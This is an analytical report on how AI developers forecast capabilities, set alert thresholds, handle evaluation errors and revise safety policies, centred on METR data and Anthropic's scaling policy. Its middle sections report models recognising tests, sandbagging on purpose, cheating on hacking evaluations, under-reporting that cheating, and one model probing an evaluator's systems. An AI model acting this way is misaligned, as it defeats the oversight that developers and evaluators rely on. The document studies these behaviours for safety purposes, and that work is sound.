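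Forecasts that growth in time horizons would soon slow have not come true so far. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, so METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet, though the forecast period lasts another year.

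### How far to trust the trend

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

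METR (2026) similarly found in March that the choice of tasks often makes its estimates uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons, the task lengths at which they succeed 80% of the time, by up to 100%. The data are weakest for long tasks. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the others. By May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

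An exponential trend also treats every doubling as an equal step, which Fithian (2026) disputes in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. While their horizons were in the 2-to-30-minute range, models would have seemed to be improving faster than they were. They have since moved into a range where difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of human time, so this effect can't easily explain why the trend has become faster.

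The most serious challenge to extrapolating time horizons comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares extrapolated horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on what their models can do in the companies' own research. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolated.

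METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while real research is messier and depends on knowing the project, so some gap is expected, but a factor of 30 is large. How useful METR's trend is for a training decision depends largely on which kind of task the feared harm resembles. Exploiting a known flaw in a browser is well specified, and the attacker knows at once whether it worked. Running an AI research programme is much more like the work in Naam's data. A developer that used METR's trend to predict both might be about right on when models could do the hacking, but expect automated research years too early.

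### From a forecast to a safety margin

A developer needs to turn its forecast into an alert threshold. This threshold must be low enough that if a model falls just short of it today, the next model tested will still be below the capability threshold.

One is growth. By the next test, t months away, horizons will have grown by a factor of 2^(t/d). The other is weak elicitation, since the model may already be more capable than its score suggests. If its true horizon could be 1.5 times as long as the measured one, the developer needs an allowance of 1.5. Growth applies to the model's true ability, so the two factors multiply:

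safety margin = growth until the next test × elicitation allowance

alert threshold = capability threshold ÷ safety margin

Suppose a company decides that a model would be dangerous once it had a time horizon of 80 hours, roughly two working weeks for an expert. It expects its next model in six months and uses an allowance of 1.5. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they will grow by a factor of 3.2 in six months. Multiplying by 1.5 gives a safety margin of 4.8, and dividing 80 hours by that margin puts the alert at about 17 hours. If horizons double every seven months, they will grow by a factor of 1.8, which gives a margin of 2.7 and an alert at about 29 hours.

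| Time to next test | Doubling time | Growth | Safety margin | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 months | 1.8 | 2.7 | 29 hours |
| 6 months | 3.6 months | 3.2 | 4.8 | 17 hours |
| 3 months | 7 months | 1.3 | 2.0 | 40 hours |
| 3 months | 3.6 months | 1.8 | 2.7 | 30 hours |

A company whose best model had a horizon of 27 hours, like the best public models in November, would have passed the 17-hour alert but not the 29-hour one, so whether it had to act would depend entirely on which doubling time it used. Testing every three months instead of every six fully offsets the faster trend, but each METR evaluation takes one to two weeks, and more frequent tests leave staff less time for elicitation.

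The allowance of 1.5 is the least well-supported number in the calculation. With an allowance of 2, the alert at the faster pace would drop to about 13 hours. The calculation also omits measurement error. If the measured horizon could be wrong by a factor of two, a model that scores 17 hours might have a true horizon of 34, and its successor could pass 100 within six months. A cautious developer would add another factor for this error, but each added factor lowers the alert towards levels that models passed long ago, where it would give no new information.

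### Anthropic's fourfold and sixfold rules

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, applied the same idea to effective compute. The company would test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and also every three months to catch gains from better tools and fine-tuning. It designed the tests with the aim of leaving a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the point where a model failed the safety test and the point where it became dangerous. Since the buffer was larger than the interval, a model that just passed one test should still have been safe at the next. The spare factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) was meant to let training continue while staff ran the tests, whereas the same factor in the example above allows for weak elicitation.

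The sixfold buffer proved hard to put into practice. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that the evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer. The company's techniques could not give such predictions confidently, so it had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions". It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary. Some of the tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts. After one round finished three days late, Anthropic extended the interval from three months to six so that testers would not have to rush.

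The fourfold rule made tests more frequent when effective compute grew faster. If effective compute grows 9-fold a year, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months. At twice that pace, or 81-fold a year, it takes less than four months. If a company instead tested every six months, effective compute would grow threefold between tests at the normal pace, well within a sixfold buffer. At the doubled pace it would grow ninefold, and a model that had passed one test could become dangerous before the next.

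The 2024 policy kept a fourfold increase as one trigger for a full assessment. A complete rewrite of the policy in February 2026 moved assessment to the company's regular Risk Reports. This suits a company that can't predict buffers with confidence, but it also makes the outcome depend more on judgment, which had become difficult. According to the same log, when Anthropic decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, it conceded that reaching this conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

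### When the pace itself changes

All of these methods rely on the rate of progress staying the same or changing slowly. But in November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and studying internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

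The published part of the case rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The difference may arise because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, making the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

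Readers outside the company cannot fully check the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. For readers who rely on METR's reading of the redacted evidence, the twofold estimate is therefore better supported than the public numbers alone would suggest.

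The finding surprised experienced forecasters. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz, who was not surprised, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, with the same pace before and after. Only the unreleased models ruled this out. A developer can see a change of pace months before outsiders, so an outside forecast that informs a training decision may already be out of date.

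METR guessed, but was very unsure, that AI itself was responsible for most of the current acceleration in AI progress, perhaps 80%. If so, the model a company is testing now will help determine how capable the next one is. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, tried to estimate how much AI must be helping researchers. If all the extra progress comes from better algorithms rather than more computing power, algorithms must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain. Improving algorithms requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speedup in algorithms is only the square root of the speedup in work, so researchers would need to be working roughly 4 to 9 times as fast. Cotra's estimate for today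 is higher, about 10 times, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

That last step could raise or lower a forecast. If ideas keep getting harder to find, AI has to speed researchers up more and more just to hold progress at its new pace, and the acceleration could fade. Cotra thinks it more likely that better models will speed up research further, so progress compounds. The public evidence is not enough to tell which will happen, since Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

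Anthropic said in a filing before its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress. Cotra thinks it has already crossed that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Anthropic may therefore have been making training decisions for months on the assumption that its models had not crossed the early warning threshold.

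A company's safety margin depends heavily on where it falls in METR's range of 1.3 to 3. In the 80-hour example, suppose the company's horizons used to double every seven months and its pace has since risen by a factor within this range. The alert should be set at about 25 hours if the new pace is 1.3 times the old one, and at about 9 hours if it is 3 times. A company that can't tell which end of the range it is at would have to use the 9-hour alert or test more often. These figures are only a rough guide, because an index of benchmark scores and a time horizon need not speed up by the same factor.

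## Errors in the results and how to decide despite them

Forecasts and alert thresholds both rely on test scores, which can be wrong in either direction. If a dangerously capable model scores low (a false negative), its developer may train a stronger successor without the safeguards it needs. A developer may also delay a harmless model for months because it scored high without having the dangerous ability (a false positive).

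### How a test misses a danger

Testers usually limit how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model may read and write on each task, and the limit is often too low to show what the model can do. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much capability these limits hide, using up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. They allowed roughly ten to a thousand times the usual number of tokens and let models submit answers repeatedly.

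The effect of raising the token limit varied widely between benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million tokens to 10 million added about 12 percentage points to the average score. Two software benchmarks that already had generous limits gained about one point or less. The most important results here come from 71 hacking tasks, in which models had to break into a system and find a hidden string of characters. All ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so nobody knows how high their scores would have gone with a higher limit.

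Newer models made better use of the extra tokens, so a developer that keeps its old limit to make scores comparable will tend to underestimate each new model's capabilities by more. AISI knowingly accepts this underestimate in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which allows only 2.5 million tokens per task because the latest models otherwise succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. That makes sense for tracking a trend, but a developer deciding whether a model is dangerous needs the score without the limit.

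Feedback can also raise scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, repeated attempts added 25 points when models learned whether each answer was right, and only 9 when they didn't. A hacker gets this kind of feedback from the target. Prompts and tools can affect scores even more. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR showing that, on some agent tasks, elicitation changed the results much more than switching to a different version of the model. For this reason, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish capability results as lower bounds and disclose how they elicited them.

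Too few attempts can also hide an ability. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on a company network that no model had completed before. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 30%, a single attempt would fail 70% of the time, and five attempts would all fail about 17% of the time. For a model with a true success rate of 10%, five attempts would all fail about 59% of the time.

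AISI got that result from a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, after an earlier one had done worse. Epoch AI traced some of the public disagreement about the model's hacking skill to the same difference between checkpoints, because several benchmark results came from the early version, which was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Decisions made during a training run rest on checkpoints, so a low score halfway through may be accurate for that checkpoint and still mislead the people deciding whether to continue.

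### Models that recognise a test

More tokens and attempts don't help if a model behaves differently because it knows it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) examined how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models read the records and answered questions about them, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally.

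The researchers then calculated how often a model rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model in each company's family did best.

Li and colleagues did not measure whether models that recognise a test behave differently because of it. The evidence on this is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one group of researchers found that when reasoning models state that they are in a test, it has little effect on their behaviour. Another group trained a model to behave differently whenever it recognised a test, so such behaviour is at least possible. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. In a case like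 that, the developer learns almost nothing from the test about the model's alignment.

A model might deliberately do badly on capability tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a blind trial to see whether testers would notice. One team prepared five models, training two of them to hide their abilities on some tests. A second team had 160 hours of staff time to work out which ones. It classified only one model correctly, missing one of the sandbaggers and wrongly labelling all three normal models as sandbaggers. The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 it would have got on average by tossing a coin.

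Training a model on a single correct answer to a test question brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model. It sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, which made it a poor way to detect sandbagging. But a developer making a training decision mainly needs to know what the model can do, so it could apply the method to every model without finding out which ones were underperforming on purpose.

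This result may not extend to every model or task. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform, and a model that began sandbagging without being trained to might be easier or harder to detect. Their tests also had clear right answers. For an open-ended task, such as designing a new kind of attack, testers may have no correct example to train the model on.

### How a test raises a false alarm

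A test raises a false alarm if its tasks are easier than the real-world work they represent. Two biology experiments published in February 2026 show how large this gap can be. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer, and access to AI models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory instead. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together resembled the steps of making a virus. Half could use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A prediction of the laboratory result based on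 the computer result would have greatly overestimated how much the models helped.

But so few people finished that the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. Within its margin of error, AI could have done anything from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and a later analysis of all the tasks together suggested that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, though with wide uncertainty. The trial also used models from mid-2025. It is good evidence that written tests exaggerated the danger at that time, but a developer shouldn't use it to dismiss a high score today.

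Hacking tests have a similar weakness. AISI's simulated company networks are small and have no active defences, and the model starts with access to them. Completing Cooling Tower is therefore weaker evidence of danger than it sounds.

Cheating by models can also cause errors. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built an AI tool to search its old test records for cheating. Models had found published solutions to hacking challenges online, and in one case CAISI had left the answer in a file that the model could open. On another test, models were supposed to exploit a specific software flaw, but some overloaded the server until it stopped responding, and the automatic grader counted this as a success. Models succeeded by cheating in 4.8% of the records for this test. On the two other benchmarks, Cybench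 and SWE-bench Verified, each type of cheating accounted for 0.3% or less. CAISI treats all these figures as minimums.

Attempts to cheat are much more common than successes. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked tried to cheat in its hacking tests, unprompted. AISI counted a model as cheating if it broke the task's rules or went outside its permitted scope, for example by searching for the solution online or attacking a system that wasn't the target. A separate AI monitor checked each model's reasoning and actions for cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates for the five models ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

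AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated. Asking the models about cheating didn't work well, since they said they had done something wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. One model, given a task that a setup error had made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems, which set off a security alert.

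AISI's staff read the records by hand before publishing, so these rates don't mean that 8% to 14% of its published successes are false. AISI believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its results. Reading the records takes time, though, and a developer with an expensive training run in progress may be reluctant to wait.

When cheating is frequent, it can make a score almost meaningless. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted it:

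| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which can miss a real capability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. In the previous section's invented example, the alert threshold was 17 or 29 hours, depending on the pace of progress. An estimate of 11.3 hours would put Sol below both thresholds, and an estimate of 71 hours would put it above both. METR considered none of its three figures for Sol robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

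### From a result to a decision

Since no test is free of these errors, a developer has to decide how much risk remains after seeing a result. A standard rule is to compare the expected loss from going ahead with the cost of waiting. The developer should pause if

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the model is dangerous, given the test result, L is the loss that a pause would avert if it is, and C is the cost of the delay. Dividing by L gives a break-even point: pause if p is greater than C ÷ L.

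L, the expected loss that a pause averts if the model is dangerous, is usually much smaller than the full harm, because a dangerous model might never cause a catastrophe and a pause might not prevent one. Suppose the feared harm is $200 billion of damage, and a pause would cut a dangerous model's chance of leading to it from 10% to 5%. L is then $10 billion. If the delay costs $500 million, pausing breaks even when the probability that the model is dangerous is 5%.

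To find p, the developer needs to know how likely the model seemed to be dangerous before the test (the prior), how often the test catches dangerous models, and how often it flags safe ones (the false-alarm rate). Suppose the prior is 10% and the false-alarm rate is 15%. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 such models, using a stronger test that catches 80% of the dangerous ones and a weaker test that catches 50%. All the numbers are illustrative.

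| | Stronger test | Weaker test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that set off the alarm | 80 | 50 |
| Dangerous models with a clean result | 20 | 50 |
| Safe models that set off the alarm | 135 | 135 |
| Safe models with a clean result | 765 | 765 |
| Risk after an alarm | 37% | 27% |
| Risk after a clean result | 2.5% | 6.1% |

Even with the stronger test, most alarms are false, because safe models outnumber dangerous ones nine to one. The developer should still pause after an alarm, because the risk is then 37%, far above the 5% break-even point. A clean result lowers the risk to 2.5%, so the developer can go ahead.

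With the weaker test, the developer should pause whatever the result, because even a clean result leaves a risk of 6.1%, which is above break-even. The test would have to catch at least 60% of dangerous models for a clean result to justify going ahead. Without any test the risk is 10%, which already calls for a pause, so testing is useful in this example only if it can show that the pause is unnecessary.

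Adding up the harm gives the same answer. At this break-even point, going ahead with a dangerous model is as bad as 20 delays. Over 1,000 models, a developer that always pauses has 1,000 delays. One that follows the stronger test pauses 215 times and misses 20 dangerous models, which is as bad as 615 delays in total. Following the weaker test is as bad as 1,185 delays, so it is worse than always pausing.

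The same arithmetic supports adding a safety margin by setting the alert threshold low. Suppose a lower threshold catches 95% of dangerous models but also flags 40% of safe ones. The developer now pauses 455 times, more than twice as many times as before, and most of those pauses are needless. But it misses only 5 dangerous models, so the total loss falls to 555.

Cutting the stronger test's false-alarm rate from 15% to 5% would make its alarms much more credible, raising the estimated risk after an alarm from 37% to 64%. But the estimated risk after a clean result would barely change, falling from 2.5% to 2.3%. A developer that wants to rely on clean results would gain more from better elicitation. A second test can also help. If two weaker tests made their mistakes independently and both came back clean, the remaining risk would be 3.7%, low enough to go ahead. If both used the same tight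 token limit, they would probably miss the same models, and the second result would add little.

Sandbagging is the worst case for this calculation. If every dangerous model could pass as safe, the test would flag only 15% of them, the same percentage as for safe models. A clean result would then leave the risk unchanged at 10%.

### If nobody knows the numbers

The example assumes that a model is either dangerous or safe, that the developer can only pause or go ahead, and that the developer knows the error rates. The example also expresses deaths and lost revenue in the same units. A real developer would have to guess at most of the inputs, and one that wanted to go ahead could choose guesses that favored doing so.

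However, the decision often doesn't require precise numbers. With the stronger test and a 5% break-even point, the developer should pause after an alarm and go ahead after a clean result for any prior between about 1% and 18%. People who disagree about the prior within that range can still agree on what to do. If they accept the 10% prior, they need only agree that the loss averted is between about 3 and 39 times the loss from delay. The range of priors is narrower for the weaker test, from about 1.6% to 8%.

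The catch rate is harder to estimate than the prior or the losses, because measuring it would require a collection of models known to be dangerous, and none exists. Deliberately built models like those of Taylor and colleagues are the closest substitute, but their study used only ten across two games, too few to estimate a rate. If the true catch rate is 65%, a clean result leaves a risk of 4.4% with a 10% prior and 5.3% with a 12% prior. Nobody can estimate priors that finely, so in such a case the developer can't decide from the arithmetic alone and should improve the test before relying on it.

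Anthropic describes a similar problem in biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them isn't strong evidence that it is high. An extensive laboratory trial that Anthropic supported did not resolve the question.

Even with good numbers, the rule gives the right answer for society only if whoever applies it counts everyone's losses. The company may not, because it bears most of the cost of a delay while other people would bear most of the harm. If it counted only a tenth of the loss as its own, its break-even point would rise from 5% to 50%, and it would go ahead even after the stronger test raised an alarm.

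### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

Some developers avoid estimating probabilities by following a precautionary rule, under which they treat a model as dangerous unless the evidence shows that it isn't. Anthropic applied such a rule to its capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy at the time required stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), if a model reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet shown that the model was far enough below it.

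One piece of evidence was a trial in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of eight to ten people, some with only basic internet resources and some who also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to *Claude 4*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, the internet group scored 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had set the limit of acceptable risk at 2.8 times.

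Opus 4 was under the limit, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the danger. The caution was reasonable, because each score had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. If both scores could be off by that much, the true ratio could be from about 1.3 to 6.3.

The rest of the evidence was mixed. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that some outside testers found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. But Opus 4 also made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers, as The Stack reported, and it did about as well as its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on some computational biology tests. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan explained the choice in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, saying that the company wasn't claiming to know the model was risky, but "we want to bias towards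 caution". Ho and Berg, writing for Epoch AI, questioned how Anthropic had reached its conclusion and whether such tests measure the risk of amateurs making bioweapons.

The decision changed the safeguards around Opus 4 but not its training. Anthropic added AI filters that block a narrow range of dangerous answers, monitoring, and rewards for people who report ways around the filters. It also used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights from theft. For example, two people have to approve access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data make it harder to steal such a large file unnoticed.

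Anthropic had also prepared safeguards after an earlier warning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold, but it had improved on some weapons-related tests, and Anthropic expected future models to come near the threshold soon. The company decided to prepare stronger protections for its next, most advanced model before knowing whether that model would need them. Its report on the decision mentions no plan to delay that model or train it differently.

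Under the expected-cost rule, the same evidence might justify safeguards but not a pause. Anthropic expected the filters to use only moderate extra computing power and block some legitimate questions by mistake, which is probably a much lower cost than delaying a model. Suppose safeguards cost a tenth as much as a pause and avert half as much loss. The break-even point for adding them is then 1%, compared with 5% for pausing. A developer with a 2.5% risk after a clean result should therefore add the safeguards and go ahead with training.

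A precautionary pause would also be harder to end. Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, and customers could use the model in the meantime. A developer that paused training until it could rule out danger might wait indefinitely, given how long laboratory trials take. Before applying this rule to training, the developer would need to decide what evidence would be enough to resume.

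## What developers' written policies require before and during training

A written safety policy is meant to settle how a developer will respond to an alarming evaluation result before one occurs, so that the developer doesn't have to decide in the middle of an expensive training run.

Most of these policies contain if-then commitments. If a model reaches a capability the policy specifies, the developer must have specified safeguards in place before continuing a specified activity. For example, if a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, its developer might have to filter dangerous answers and protect its weights from theft before releasing it.

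Whether a commitment to act on dangerous-capability results affects training depends on which activity it restricts. If it restricts only release, the developer can keep training the dangerous model, use it internally and start on a stronger successor. A commitment that restricts training requires the developer to stop the run after the same test result. Security requirements fall between the two, because the weights need protection as soon as they exist.

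Anthropic hoped that its commitment not to train or launch models without certain safeguards would push its staff to get those safeguards ready faster. It also hoped that other companies would copy the policy, and that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments to act. A single company probably couldn't achieve the safeguards that Anthropic expected to need at the highest levels.

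### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next AI Safety Level. But the policy defined safeguards in detail only for Levels 2 and 3, the nearest levels at the time. It left Level 4 and above, the levels for the most dangerous models, largely undefined.

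Anthropic's policy also had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the footnotes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival whose work was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version made the exception much easier to use, letting Anthropic reduce its safeguards if another developer would pass, or was "on track to imminently pass", one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to argue to the US government for regulation.

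Version 2.0, from October 2024, required Anthropic staff to make a positive argument that a model was far enough below each threshold, instead of running tests chosen in advance. Under this version, if an existing model needed Level 3 security that Anthropic did not yet have, the company would also not train any equally or more capable model. Staff would compare the new model with the existing one during pretraining and, if it caught up, pause until the security was ready. Few developers have written a rule that connects a test result so directly to a running training job.

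Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, version 2.1 dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time Anthropic had models at the current one. In May, version 2.2 removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that Level 3 security had to stop. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger at this level came from many users getting past a model's safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a widely shared trick than through theft.

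That may well be right, but Anthropic made the change in the same month that it first applied Level 3 safeguards, to Claude Opus 4. An if-then commitment is weaker if the developer can change the required action just before it has to comply. Still, the May policy kept the original description of the whole document as a public commitment by Anthropic "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

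### When Anthropic would delay now

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For biological and chemical weapons, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as its Level 3 safeguards. Stronger measures, such as security that would stop a foreign state from stealing model weights, appear only as recommendations for the industry.

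Anthropic's policy requires it to delay development only in circumstances set out in an appendix on competitors. These circumstances apply to "highly capable" models, meaning ones that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research. The table is based on version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July and was still listed as current by Anthropic on 2 December.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
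|---|---|
| It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, with "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed to do so, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does |
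| At least one competitor has or will soon have such a model and can't make that argument | No required delay |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The third row isn't in the appendix, but it follows from the first two and may describe the most likely situation. In ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Unless "soon" means within weeks, Anthropic will seldom have a clear enough lead for the first row to apply, and one careless competitor is enough to prevent the second from applying.

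The appendix also doesn't cover a model that is dangerous only in biology. If Anthropic couldn't provide the safeguards such a model needed, it would break its promise to maintain them, but Williams and Freund consider it unclear whether the company would pause.

In July Anthropic revised the threshold. If AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would be without them, but ideas became harder to find and overall progress stayed at its old pace, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because the steady trend might continue. This is a reasonable way to define runaway progress, but it also means that a model could do most of a company's research without triggering the delay or outside review that the policy attaches to highly capable models, provided it could not fully replace the researchers.

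Anthropic can pause even when the policy doesn't require it. The company made this explicit in version 3.1, in April, and added that it had always been true. The current text goes slightly further and says the company "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases to make its models safer. This leaves the decision to the company's judgment at the time, which the original commitment was supposed to constrain.

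### Risk Reports and the roadmap

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a requirement to explain its decisions publicly. Its regular Risk Reports cover its released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. For each harm of concern, a report describes the evidence about the models' capabilities, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. Anthropic must then explain whether and why it believes the benefits justify that risk.

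The policy distinguishes absolute risk from marginal risk, which is what Anthropic's own models add to the danger that other companies' models already pose. If, hypothetically, all advanced AI together created a 5% chance of catastrophe and withdrawing Anthropic's models would lower it to 4.9%, the absolute risk would be very high but the marginal risk would be 0.1 percentage points. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge high absolute risk even in such a case. If it goes ahead partly because its marginal risk is low, it must also describe how its safeguards compare with its competitors', the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to bring about regulation.

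The main weakness of these reports for training decisions is that they come too late for the models they assess, although they can inform the decision to train the next model. They cover models that the public or Anthropic's staff already use, so they exclude a model still in training unless staff are using a version of it. Version 3.4 requires an extra analysis within 30 days if Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed publicly, but this analysis also comes after internal deployment.

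Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists public but non-binding goals for improvement, with target dates. One was to build an internal method for finding ways around the company's biological and chemical weapons filters, at least as effective as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. A newer goal bears more directly on training. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date because rules against deploying dangerous models may not be enough.

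### The argument over the dropped promise

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. If Anthropic stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

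Anthropic also had practical reasons. The thresholds, including those for biology, had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Anthropic could add safeguards as a precaution, but uncertain results were poor evidence for persuading others to act. The highest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, described the highest of its security levels as "currently not possible" and said that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

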